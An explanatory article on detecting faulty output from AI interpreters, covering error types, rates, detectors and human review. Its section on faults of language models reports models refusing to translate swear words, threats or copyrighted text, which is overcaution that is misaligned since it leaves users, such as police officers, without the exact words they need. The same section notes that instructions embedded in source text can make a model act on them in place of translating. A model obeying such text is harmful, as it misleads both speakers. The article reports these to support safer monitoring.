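# Monitoring AI interpreters for unexpected output and calling in a human to check

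## How AI interpreters work and where a monitor sits

An AI interpreter translates speech or text between people while they communicate. Doctors, police officers and travellers use AI interpreters, often as phone apps, when they share no language with the other person and no human interpreter is available. The people on each side seldom know both languages, so a wrong translation may go unnoticed.

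One remedy is to add a monitor, a second process that scores each segment of the translation while the system is in use. A segment is usually a sentence or a short stretch of speech. The monitor raises an alarm at unexpected output, meaning output that departs from what a translation of the source should look like, such as an invented sentence or a missing "not". A person qualified in both languages then checks the segment. What a monitor can detect depends partly on the data available to it, which depends on the interpreter's design.

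### Chains and single models

The older design, called a cascade, links three systems. Speech recognition software turns the speaker's words into text, a translation model translates the text, and speech synthesis reads the translation aloud. The newer design is a single model that translates speech directly into text or speech in the other language. Many recent single models are SpeechLLMs, which are large language models with an added component that converts audio into a form the language model can process much as it processes text.

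*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert et al., 2025) compared six SpeechLLMs with twelve cascades and four older direct models, across 13 language pairs and nine conditions such as background noise, accents and hesitant speech. Cascades were the most reliable overall, though the newest SpeechLLMs matched or beat them in some settings. All the models had fewer than 32 billion parameters, so the comparison leaves out the largest commercial systems. For spoken output, *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami et al., 2026) tested 1,248 combinations of system and language. The best and worst designs differed by more than 30% in how natural the voice sounded, but by only a few points in translation quality. Either design therefore still needs a monitor, and the choice between them mostly affects what information the monitor has.

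A cascade produces a transcript and a translation, which a monitor can compare. The natural place for the monitor is just before speech synthesis, when the translation exists but the listener has not yet heard it. The comparison can miss errors in the transcript itself. If the recogniser writes "fifty milligrams" where the doctor said "fifteen", the translation model will translate "fifty" correctly and the two texts will match. Catching that error requires checking the transcript against the audio, for instance with a second recogniser.

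A single model does not have to produce a transcript. The end-to-end models that Koudounas and colleagues tested do emit translated text alongside the speech, so a monitor can score the translation as text, but the operator has to run a separate recogniser to get a transcript of the source speech. Single models may still make recognition errors. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) presents evidence that current speech language models behave internally like a speech recogniser followed by a language model. One of them, Ultravox, was nearly indistinguishable from an explicit chain that used the same language model. If this holds widely, a single model can still turn "fifteen" into "fifty", with no transcript to show the error.

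Speech synthesis can also garble a correct translation. Koudounas and colleagues separated translation errors from synthesis errors by scoring each translation twice, once as text and once from a transcript of the synthetic voice. A live monitor could do the same, but this would add more delay.

### How a model produces a translation

In both designs, the component that writes the translation is usually a language model, which produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the tokens already written. The software then selects one, appends it and repeats the process until it selects the token that marks the end of the text. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same sentence can be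 translated differently on two runs.

In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) examined a real hospital discharge instruction that told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until they had talked to their kidney doctor. In clinical English, "hold" means to stop taking the drug for now. Google Translate's Spanish version told the patient to keep the medicine, and its Chinese version told them to keep taking it. The clinicians who reviewed the translations rated both errors as potentially life-threatening.

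Suppose that, for the first Spanish word, a model assigns a probability of 0.48 to "Mantenga" (keep), 0.31 to "Suspenda" (stop) and 0.09 to "Guarde" (store), with the rest spread across thousands of other tokens. These figures are invented, and the example treats whole words as tokens. Greedy decoding picks "Mantenga". The model then continues with "el medicamento para el riñón hasta que hable con su nefrólogo". Each of these eleven words might have a probability of 0.95, because they follow naturally from what came before.

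The probability of the whole translation $y$ given the source $x$ is the product of the steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

For this sentence, the product is 0.48 × 0.95¹¹, or about 0.27. Long sentences have low products however good they are, so detectors usually average the logarithms of the probabilities over the $T$ tokens instead. Converted back into a probability per token, the average for this sentence is 0.90. If the first word had been as probable as the others, the average would have been 0.95. The mistake could kill the patient, but it lowers the average by only 0.05 because the other eleven words all have high probabilities.

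A more basic limit is that the probabilities measure how well a word fits the patterns of the training data, not whether it is correct. A model trained mostly on examples where "hold" means "keep" could also give "Mantenga" a probability of 0.95 when it is wrong, and a monitor looking for low probabilities would miss the error. Many commercial services also return only the finished text, so the monitor can't see the probabilities.

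### Why the users cannot be the safeguard

With most tools, the user can catch errors. A driver can see that a navigation app has directed the car towards a lake. In translation, neither the sender nor the receiver can read both the source and the output, so neither can compare them. Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*, treat this as a central obstacle to justified trust in these systems. They interviewed 20 American clinicians, including a surgeon who used Google Translate only for Spanish because they could tell whether the result was correct. Other clinicians could not check the output. A family physician described using it out of "sheer desperation" at six in the morning, after a long wait on hold for an interpreter.

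Modern systems translate fluently even when they get the meaning wrong, and Deng and colleagues cite research in which fluent but inadequate translations did not lower people's trust. Human interpreters partly make up for this by speaking up when there is a problem. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025) describes how an interpreter may ask the speaker to clarify, say they are unsure of a word, or refuse to work in bad acoustics, while current speech translation systems can do very little of this. A monitor outside the system is a way to flag doubtful output that the system doesn't flag itself.

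A traffic stop in Kansas shows how long a conversation can continue when nobody can check the translation. In September 2017 a state trooper who spoke no Spanish typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and the driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, read the Spanish on the screen. The trooper asked to search the car, took the reply as consent and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. Google Translate renders "Can I search the car" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which it translates back as "Can I find the car?" The trooper testified that he could not verify the translations but had felt that the answers were "appropriate". A professional interpreter who reviewed the recording counted nine times that the driver said he did not understand.

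In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas excluded drugs found in a search from evidence. The prosecution had argued, correctly, that someone who doesn't speak Spanish can never tell whether an interpretation by software or by a person is accurate. The judge nonetheless found it unreasonable to rely on the software for consent to a search, especially when an officer had more reliable options.

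Another error led to the arrest of a Palestinian construction worker. In October 2017 he posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook, with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". According to Ynetnews, Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement and released him after discovering the mistake during questioning. A police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest to Magid (2017), whose article *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* also cites a Haaretz report that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest.

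Some of these faults would be much easier for a monitor to catch than others. "Attack them" has nothing to do with "good morning", so almost any comparison of meaning should flag it. The interpreter testified that the Spanish question in Kansas was a literally correct translation. It failed because it didn't convey what the trooper needed it to mean, and a monitor that scores sentences one at a time could easily rate it highly.

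### How often harmful errors occur

Khoong and colleagues made an early measurement of how often Google Translate made errors after its 2017 redesign. They used it to translate 100 sets of emergency department discharge instructions (647 sentences) into Spanish and Chinese. Bilingual translators then put the output back into English for clinicians to judge. Google Translate was accurate for 92% of sentences in Spanish and 81% in Chinese. Errors in 15 Spanish sentences (2%) and 50 Chinese sentences (8%) risked clinically significant harm. For sentences about medication, the shares were 6% and 16%.

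Those figures are now history, and later researchers have used other systems and other units:

| Source | System | Unit judged | Share with an error that could affect care | Human professionals on the same material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoong and colleagues | Google Translate, after 2017 | Sentence | Spanish 2%, Chinese 8% | Not tested |
| Martos and colleagues | Azure AI Translator | Section of 30–80 words | Spanish 7%, Vietnamese 41%, Chinese 52%, Somali 92% | Spanish 7%, Vietnamese 14%, Chinese 20%, Somali 13% |
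| Feinberg and colleagues | Google Translate, by voice | Spoken passage of 33–140 words | 33% over six languages, from 14% (Spanish, Vietnamese) to 57% (Burmese) | 5% over six languages |
| Carreras Tartak and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Full set of instructions | Spanish: none in 100 | Not tested |

The rows do not form a trend, because the units differ in length and a longer unit has more room for an error. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, also counted errors that would only delay care. Their most useful result is that professional translators did no better than the machine in Spanish but far better in the other three languages. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *There's not an APP for That*, come closest to testing live interpreting. An investigator read 14 passages of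 real doctors' speech into the app, and qualified medical interpreters rendered the same passages. The individual percentages are rough because each language had only 14 passages.

Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had physicians and interpreters review 100 translations. One reviewer flagged one translation over a regional word for "concussion", and the team then judged it acceptable. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate and put the potential for harm at 6% or less across Spanish, Chinese and Russian. The review *Beyond translation* describes that figure as a share of whole instruction sets. By comparison, if the harmful errors in the 2019 study had occurred independently, they would have affected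 roughly 14% of the Spanish sets and 41% of the Chinese ones. Translation of common languages has clearly improved. The systems tested are all older than the best models of late 2026, so rates of harmful errors are probably lower now, but these studies don't show by how much for Somali or Burmese.

### One sentence through the loop

U.S. rules already require human review of machine translations of critical medical documents, as Martos and colleagues note. In a live conversation, a person who checked every sentence might as well interpret, so the monitor has to select the few segments that need human review. For example, a doctor might tell a patient who speaks only Spanish, "Hold the kidney medicine until you speak with your kidney doctor." The scores below are again invented.

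1. The interpreter transcribes the sentence and translates it as "Mantenga el medicamento para el riñón hasta que hable con su nefrólogo".
2. The monitor takes the source and the translation, and the token probabilities if the system provides them, and computes a score of 0.64 on a scale from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect). It has to be reference-free, meaning that it works without a human translation to compare against.
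3. The monitor compares the score with the threshold, which the clinic has set at 0.70. The score is lower, so it raises an alarm.
4. The software holds the segment. The patient hears nothing yet, and the doctor's screen shows that a check is under way. At 0.70 or above, the translation would have gone straight to speech synthesis.
5. An interpreter on call reads both versions, replaces "Mantenga" with "Suspenda" and releases the sentence.
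6. The software logs the source, both translations, the score, the interpreter's verdict and the time.

The log lets people check later what was said. In the Kansas case, nobody had a record of what the trooper typed or what appeared on the screen, so the court could not establish which question the driver had answered. A log also lets the clinic measure how well its monitor works, but only if someone occasionally checks a sample of the released segments too. Otherwise the clinic won't find the mistakes that the monitor let through.

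If the kidney sentence had scored 0.82, the patient would have heard "Mantenga". That would have been a miss. The miss rate is the share of faulty segments that the monitor does not flag. If the monitor had stopped a correct translation of "Take this with food", that would have been a false alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of fault-free segments that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real fault. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all segments that contain the fault.

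Let the clinic translate 1,000 segments with a base rate of 2%, close to the 2019 figure for Spanish. Twenty segments are faulty and 980 are sound. A monitor with a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 10% flags 16 of the faulty segments and 98 of the sound ones. The interpreter on call receives 114 alarms, of which 16 are real, a precision of 14%. In general, with base rate $b$, miss rate $m$ and false alarm rate $f$:

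$$\text{precision} = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

At a base rate of 8%, the 2019 figure for Chinese, the same monitor has a precision of 41%. If a better translation model lowers the base rate to 0.1%, precision falls below 1%, and the interpreter on call checks more than a hundred alarms for each real error.

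## What counts as unexpected output

Someone has to decide which segments are faulty before a miss rate or a false alarm rate can be calculated. This is difficult because many translations that look odd are correct, and dangerous ones often look ordinary.

In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) give examples from their work at Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider. A language model translated "Al's was around the corner" into Italian as "il negozio di Al era dietro l'angolo", which means "Al's shop was around the corner". The English has no word for "shop", but an Italian reader needs one. Other translations expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales" and replaced "A&E", the British term for a hospital emergency department, with the Italian "pronto soccorso". Good human translators add explanations like these too. A monitor that looks for words with no counterpart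 in the source could flag all three. But if a translation changes "5 mg" to "50 mg", the same monitor would miss the error because every word still has a counterpart.

Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, measured how often unusual translations are wrong. Four models (Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) translated 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali into English. Each passage already had three established English translations by humans. The researchers converted every translation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how far the machine's version lay from the human ones:

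$$\text{drift} = \frac{\lVert c - \bar{r} \rVert}{\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \lVert r_i - \bar{r} \rVert}$$

Here $c$ is the embedding of the machine translation, $r_1$ to $r_3$ are the embeddings of the three human translations, and $\bar{r}$ is their average. A drift of 1 means the machine translation is about as far from $\bar{r}$ as a typical human translation is.

Of the 6,800 machine translations, 1,203 had a drift above 1.5. A panel of three other language models judged 865 of these (72%) to be valid but different translations. It found minor errors in 169 and major errors, which would mislead a reader, in the other 169. Among translations with a drift above 3, 52% had major errors. One of the researchers also checked 200 translations with a drift below 1.5 and found major errors in three. About 5,600 translations fell in this range, so some 80 major errors may have looked normal, though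 this estimate is loose because it rests on three cases. The panel also missed a third of the major errors that the researcher had identified in a test sample.

A live monitor cannot calculate this drift because it has no human translations to compare with. But any monitor that looks only for unusual output is likely to have the same two problems. Most of its alarms will be for valid translations, and it will miss some serious errors.

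### Repetition and detached output

Researchers first described hallucinations, meaning translated content with no basis in the source, in neural systems trained only to translate. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) built a German–English system of this type to test detectors. Professional translators annotated 3,415 of its more suspicious outputs and found 294 hallucinations, which fell into three groups.

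In 86 cases, the output repeated words or phrases for no reason. A German sentence defining the term "aporia" became "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." Another 90 outputs were strongly detached: they kept only a trace of the source. A complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a description of a hotel in the centre of Stockholm. The remaining 118 were fully detached. One source sentence invited guests to open the windows and admire the view, and the output was "The staff were very friendly and helpful." When Vasileva and Sim reused part of this dataset, they found this sentence 104 times, paired with unrelated sources.

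A listener would notice the repetition immediately. The sentence about friendly staff is harder to catch because it is fluent and would sound natural at a hotel reception.

Newer models still produce output detached from the source, especially in languages with little training data. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial systems on pandemic-related text in 36 languages. GPT-5.4 translated a Kanuri clause about limits on surveillance as a statement that people have ten fingers and ten toes. The older GPT-4o translated the Nigerian Fulfulde for "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." Many of the hallucinations had religious themes, possibly because religious texts make up much of the written material in these languages. A model that can interpret little of the source tends to produce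 text that is common in its training data.

### Faults that came with language models

A system trained only to translate always attempts a translation, but a language model receives the text with an instruction to translate it, which it can fail to follow. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) found that the hallucinations of ChatGPT and GPT-4 differed in kind from those of earlier systems. Many were in the wrong language, contained extra text or were failed attempts to translate. In one case, the model replied that the source was an English sentence, so "there is no way to translate it to Vietnamese".

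*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of two such faults. The first is leaving text untranslated. A model asked to translate the chat message "tbh i liked you blah blah blah" into Chinese returned a tidier version in English. The second is translating into the wrong language. A model asked for Japanese translated a line about small arms into Chinese. Models mostly confused similar languages, often writing Spanish when asked for Portuguese, and Chinese when asked for Japanese, which uses many of the same characters.

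Refusals are another new fault. Vasileva and Sim cite a user's complaint, containing a swear word, about a file that would not open. The model produced an apology for not feeling "comfortable" with the phrase instead of a Russian, Chinese or Japanese translation. Vasileva and Sim also saw refusals over threatening language and copyrighted material. A refusal over a threat could be serious in a police interview, where the officer may most need to know the exact words. Sometimes a separate filter causes the problem. Bansal and colleagues found that OpenAI's content filters wrongly blocked some translations of pandemic text, leaving the user nothing to read.

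Models also add commentary. When the source was just "1/3", one model wrote that no translation was needed because it was a fraction, then offered a Japanese version anyway. On a screen this is a minor nuisance, but an AI interpreter might read the comment aloud as if the speaker had said it.

*TransClean* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) examined this extra text in 792,000 outputs from 12 openly available models. Explanations were the most common type, at about a third of the noisy outputs, followed by alternative translations (15%) and off-topic replies (12%). Alternative translations can confuse listeners, who may hear two versions with different meanings. Gemma 3 27B added text or used the wrong language in over 97% of outputs when the prompt did not ask for only the translation, and in 3% when it did. Across all 12 models, the rate with that request ranged from 3% to 17%.

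Those rates are rough, because Qian and Scherrer estimated them with a language detector and a search for words such as "explanation". Nine of the 12 models scored between 3.2% and 4.2%, which is surprisingly uniform for such different models. The search may have flagged some clean translations that contained those words.

Source text can also contain instructions deliberately aimed at the model, or sentences that just read like commands. The model receives the operator's instruction and the source as one stream of text, so it may act on the source instead of translating it. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 texts, images and recordings that most leading systems translate badly, and labels three of them as cases of this kind. In one, most language models followed the embedded instruction, while Google Translate translated it. If the monitor is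 a language model, the same text could mislead it too.

### Invented additions, large and small

Some invented additions are easy to spot when someone compares the translation with the original. Bansal and colleagues found that Gemini, translating a Dinka sentence about drive-in testing in several large cities, added that the people tested "were all remembered in prayer". Wu and colleagues describe a less obvious addition. The original message said that someone "got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs", and the Chinese translation added that the person had bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

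Vasileva and Sim proposed a separate category, "minimally detached", for the smallest additions, which are a word or two that fit the context perfectly but are not in the source. In their main example, an English sentence begins "The acceleration of its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation replaced "its" with "North Korea's". In other cases, a view of the sea became a "breathtaking" view and a large colour screen became "large and bright". In a set of 197 English–Italian segments that language models translated in 2023, the translators pointed to 22 additions in their comments.

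In both "North Korea's" and "Al's shop", the model made explicit something that the source had left out. "Shop" is a safe guess, but the "its" that the model rendered as "North Korea's" could have referred to Iran if the previous sentence was about Iran. A monitor that scores one sentence at a time can't tell whether "North Korea's" is a helpful clarification or a fabrication, because it would need the earlier sentences as well.

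### Omissions and critical errors

An omission is source content that is missing from the translation. In one example from the German–English dataset, the source mentioned Brussels and June and said that something had been recorded or taken up there, but the system's output was only "Brussels". The dataset labelled this a hallucination, and Vasileva and Sim objected because the system had added nothing. Guerreiro and colleagues do define omissions and mistranslated names as errors separate from hallucinations. In their view, a wrong name is a failed attempt to translate part of the source, whereas a hallucination is detached from the source.

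Omissions are particularly hard for the listener to notice because nothing sounds wrong. *M^2PO* (2025), a paper on training translation models, points out that fluent wording often hides both omissions and hallucinations. The Dinka sentence about testing had both faults. It left out the drive-in sites and the large cities and included the prayer instead.

A critical error changes the meaning in a way that could cause harm. These errors usually involve numbers, names or negation, where a very small change in the text can greatly change the meaning. If "do not take this with alcohol" loses its "not", the result is still a normal sentence about medicine. Real errors are often messier than a single missing word. Bansal and colleagues report a Lingala sentence in which Pakistan said it would not evacuate its citizens from China. In Gemini's translation, the "not" was missing and Pakistan was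 launching a person into space with China.

Their most worrying example is less absurd. In a Kanuri sentence, Turkey had seized hundreds of ventilators on their way to Spain, but in Gemini's English translation, Turkey was sending ventilators to Spain. Either event was plausible during the pandemic, so an English reader would have no reason to question the translation. In an Oromo sentence about animals in which the virus had not reproduced, GPT-5.4 changed "pigs, ducks, and chickens" to "sheep, donkeys, and chickens". That translation is also hard to doubt without the source.

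Models sometimes translate an ordinary word as a name. Zouhar and colleagues include a Czech sentence that begins with "Frnk", a word for a whooshing sound. Gemma 4 treated it as a misspelling and wrote "Frank". A model can also confuse who did what to whom. In one of the Pali passages, the daughters of the demon Māra offer to capture the Buddha for their father, but the machine translation had them capturing Māra instead.

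Among the 169 major errors in unusual Pali translations, Metzger and colleagues counted 52 omissions, 22 confusions of roles, 20 additions, 18 negation errors and 5 errors in lists or numbers. Most of the rest involved Buddhist terms. A monitor that caught every invented addition would have caught only 12% of the major errors. The mix of errors depends heavily on the model, and Grok 4.3 alone produced 48 of the 52 omissions. Number errors are probably underrepresented because the researchers selected translations by drift, and changing one digit barely alters the embedding of a whole passage.

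### How often hallucinations occur

The largest count of hallucinations from commercial language models comes from HalloMTBench, a test set that Wu and colleagues released in October 2025. They wanted a harder test because leading models had reached a hallucination rate of 0% on older tests.

The dataset started with about 4.07 million English sentences with translations in 11 widely used languages, including Spanish, Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max each translated all of them, producing about 16.3 million outputs. Three judge models (language models prompted to assess translations) then checked the outputs for repetition, untranslated text, the wrong language and invented additions. If at least two judges flagged an output, it went to a team of five professional linguists. The final set contains 5,435 confirmed hallucinations.

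The team then tested 17 models on the source sentences of those 5,435 cases. Hallucination rates ranged from 33% for GPT-4o-mini to 84% for Seed-X-PPO, a small translation model from ByteDance. The others were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, three Gemini models, six Qwen models, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and Tencent's Hunyuan-MT. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the test included only sentences on which a model had already failed.

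Dividing 5,435 by the original 16.3 million outputs gives a better estimate of the base rate, 0.033%, or about 1 in 3,000. This is a rough lower bound for those four models, since the linguists never saw the hallucinations that the judges missed. It also excludes omissions, wrong numbers and ordinary mistranslations. At this rate, the clinic's monitor from the earlier example, with a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 10%, would raise about 375 alarms for every hallucination it caught.

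Live conversation may be riskier than this average because many turns, such as "Where does it hurt?", are under 50 characters. Texts that short had the highest hallucination rate, about 0.24%. The rate was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer ones.

The language matters much more. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), human annotators checked translations between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language with much less written material. Across five models and 200 sentences in each direction, they found hallucinated or inconsistent content in roughly 13% to 17% of the outputs. Their definition was broader than the one behind HalloMTBench, but that could hardly explain a several hundredfold difference.

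Small models also fail far more often. *Finding the Translation Switch* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B, which is small enough to run on a phone. A judge model found hallucinations in 19% of its translations from English into Chinese and 42% of those into Arabic. These figures include empty outputs and refusals, which the 2022 definition does not cover. A clinic that compares published rates has to check what each one includes.

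Results from 2026 cover newer models, but none updates the figure of 1 in 3,000. Zouhar and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on 911 especially difficult texts. Gemini met all the requirements for a correct translation in 37% to 44% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 28% to 36%, depending on which language model did the checking. One of the texts says that two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, and both models used a Czech word for female nurses. As with HalloMTBench, the texts were chosen because models fail on them, so these results don't give everyday failure rates either. In the full collection of 3,456 examples, the researchers labelled 223 as producing irrelevant output, 48 incomplete output and 44 refusals.

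Bansal and colleagues, who did not pick sentences for their difficulty, had people rate some of the 2026 translations into English. For Hindi, three of the four raters found no critical errors in Gemini's output, and the fourth found them in 2.4% of sentences. For Dinka, the four raters found critical errors in 38%, 52%, 55% and 60% of the same sentences. So even qualified people can disagree widely about which errors are critical, and a clinic's measured miss rate will depend partly on who does the checking.

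### Which faults the listener would notice

Nobody has measured visibility and harm for all these faults together, so the ratings below are judgements based on the cases above. They apply to a listener who knows only the target language.

| Output | Example | Would the listener notice? | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "Aporia is the name of aporia…" | Almost always | Low: the message is lost, but the listener can ask again |
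| Untranslated text or wrong language | Chinese instead of Japanese | Almost always | Low: mainly delay |
| Refusal or blank output | An apology in place of a sentence with a swear word | Usually | Moderate: high if the message is urgent |
| Added commentary | A remark that "1/3" needs no translation | Usually | Low, unless the listener attributes it to the speaker |
| Output that follows an instruction in the source | A reply instead of a translation | Sometimes | Low to high, depending on the instruction |
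| Fully or strongly detached output | Friendly hotel staff instead of a view | Only if it doesn't fit the conversation | High |
| Large invented addition | Patients "remembered in prayer" | Sometimes | Moderate to high |
| Tiny plausible addition | "North Korea's" instead of "its" | Hardly ever | Usually low, occasionally high |
| Omission | "Brussels" with the month missing | Hardly ever | High if it removes a warning or condition |
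| Wrong number or name | 50 mg instead of 5 mg | Hardly ever | Very high for doses |
| Lost "not" or reversed meaning | Ventilators sent instead of seized | Hardly ever | Very high |
| Helpful expansion (not a fault) | "New South Wales" for "NSW" | Rarely | None, but it can cause a false alarm |

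## Warning signs inside the translating model

Whoever runs a translation model can monitor its token probabilities and internal values, as well as the finished text. The internal values show how strongly each source word influenced the result.

### Probability

The most common score is the average logarithm of the token probabilities, known as the length-normalised log-probability:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t$$

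Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the translation $y$, and $p_t$ is the probability the model assigned to token $t$ when generating it. The score is 0 if every token had a probability of 1, and it falls as the probabilities fall. Researchers call a model confident when the score is high.

A German–English system hallucinated "The staff were very friendly and helpful" when translating a sentence about opening the windows. If the model gave the seven English words probabilities of 0.10, 0.08, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.90 (invented figures, again treating words as tokens), the logarithms would add up to −6.19 and the score would be −0.88, equivalent to a probability of 0.41 per word. The kidney sentence that wrongly began with "Mantenga" scores −0.11, or 0.90 per word. With a threshold of −0.5, the monitor would stop the hallucination but let through the kidney sentence, which tells the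 patient to keep taking the drug. Averaging therefore suits output that goes wrong in several places.

### Repeated runs, attention and source contribution

A second signal is disagreement between repeated runs. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. If the operator leaves it on during translation, each run uses a slightly different network and may produce a different sentence. The monitor can generate ten versions and measure their average similarity to the original translation. Low similarity suggests that the original was partly due to chance.

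Attention weights control how much the model draws on each token when it chooses the next one. Researchers had long suspected that a model was hallucinating when most of its attention went to the marker at the end of the source sentence, which carries hardly any meaning. A related test counts the source words whose total attention over the whole translation was below 0.2.

Attention is only a rough guide to what affected the output. Source-contribution methods trace each output word back through the network's layers and calculate what share of the influence on it came from the source words and what share came from the output words already written. If the source's average share is low, the model wrote the sentence mainly by continuing its own text.

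### The German–English experiment

In 2022, Guerreiro and colleagues compared most of these signals on the same translations. They trained a German–English model on two-thirds of 5.8 million sentence pairs. They then removed noisy pairs from the rest and had the model translate the remaining sentences, about 1.3 million. For each detector, they selected the 250 worst-scoring translations and another 250 at random from roughly the worst 0.4%.

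This produced the 3,415 annotated translations described earlier. Of these, 294 were hallucinations, 1,073 had lesser errors, and 2,048 (60%) were correct, even though a detector had flagged them as suspicious.

Log-probability was the best detector that worked without a human reference translation. It performed about as well as COMET, a trained metric that uses one. COMET-QE, the quality estimation model of the time, predicted quality from the source and the output alone. It caught fewer than half as many hallucinations as the simple uncertainty signals. It was good at finding ordinary errors but often scored hallucinations no lower than ordinary errors. One likely reason is that its training data contained few terrible translations. Raising an alarm only when both COMET-QE and log-probability flagged a sentence would have missed nearly 80% of the hallucinations that log-probability caught.

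The suspicion about the end marker was wrong, as almost all the translations this test flagged were correct. Counting neglected source words worked better, though log-probability had already flagged nearly all the hallucinations that the count found. But the count was by far the best detector of omissions, because a phrase that the model skips receives little attention. Detecting omissions may matter more to an AI interpreter's users, who hardly ever notice them.

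The translators saw only sentences selected by the detectors, so a hallucination that every detector missed is probably not among the 294. The experiment therefore ranks the detectors but does not give their true miss rates.

### Retrying a flagged translation

Hallucinated translations changed a lot between dropout runs, which suggested that some of the alternatives might be correct. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations flagged by log-probability, generated ten alternatives for each with dropout, and used COMET-QE to pick the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of hallucinations fell by two thirds. COMET-QE worked well for choosing among alternatives even though it was poor at detecting hallucinations.

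In one case, the source described mobile phones that can do everything except the laundry and the vacuuming, but the model's first translation was about friendly staff. Its retry was about phones that seem able to do everything "except on laundry and dustproofing". The researchers list this as a successful correction, but a clinic might want a stricter standard because "vacuuming" is still mistranslated.

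Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, got a smaller improvement from the same method on 200 harder sentences. At first, 55% of the translations were hallucinations and only 20% were correct. After the retry, 22% were still hallucinations and 54% were correct. An AI interpreter could retry automatically before calling in a human, but releasing the new translation without another check would be unsafe.

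### Source contribution against sentence similarity

Dale and colleagues also tested new detectors on the same German–English translations, 323 of which they counted as hallucinations. One detector measured how much the source contributed to the translation on average. Another used LaBSE, a separate model that scores how similar the source and translation are in meaning.

In the table, AUC is the probability, in per cent, that a detector rates a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random non-hallucinated translation, so 50 is no better than guessing. The remaining columns give precision when the threshold is loose enough to catch 90% of the hallucinations.

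| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all hallucinations | Precision, fully detached only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| Source contribution | 84.9 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 14.2% | 6.0% |
| Sentence similarity (LaBSE) | 91.7 | 25.9% | 70.3% |

Source contribution was more than twice as precise as log-probability at detecting output unrelated to the source. It was no better than log-probability at detecting all types of hallucination together, probably because it is averaged over the whole sentence. If half the words are faithful to the source, they raise the average.

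The precision figures imply many false alarms. Hallucinations made up about 9% of this dataset, so flagging everything would give a precision of 9%. To catch 90% of them by log-probability, a monitor would also have to flag about 58% of the translations that weren't hallucinations, compared with about 27% using LaBSE. A live monitor should do better, because some of those flagged translations would contain lesser errors and ordinary traffic has fewer doubtful sentences than this dataset. Still, log-probability was the best reference-free detector of 2022 only because the others were so weak.

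### When low probability stops working

A year later, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues found in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) that using probability to detect hallucinations could be worse than guessing. They trained English–Chinese and German–English models, and bilingual annotators labelled about 400 translations for each pair. Probability had an AUC of 38 on German–English and 50, the same as guessing, on English–Chinese.

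The choice of text probably explains much of the conflict with the 2022 result. Guerreiro and colleagues tested sentences from the same collection they had used for training. Xu and colleagues gave their German–English model European Union legislation, which was unlike most of its training data. The model assigned low probabilities to faithful translations that contained rare words, and could assign high ones to hallucinations made of common words. Log-probability had also helped to choose the 2022 dataset, whereas Xu and colleagues used other metrics to find candidates. A clinic that runs a general-purpose model on drug names and diagnoses is closer to the conditions of the 2023 test.

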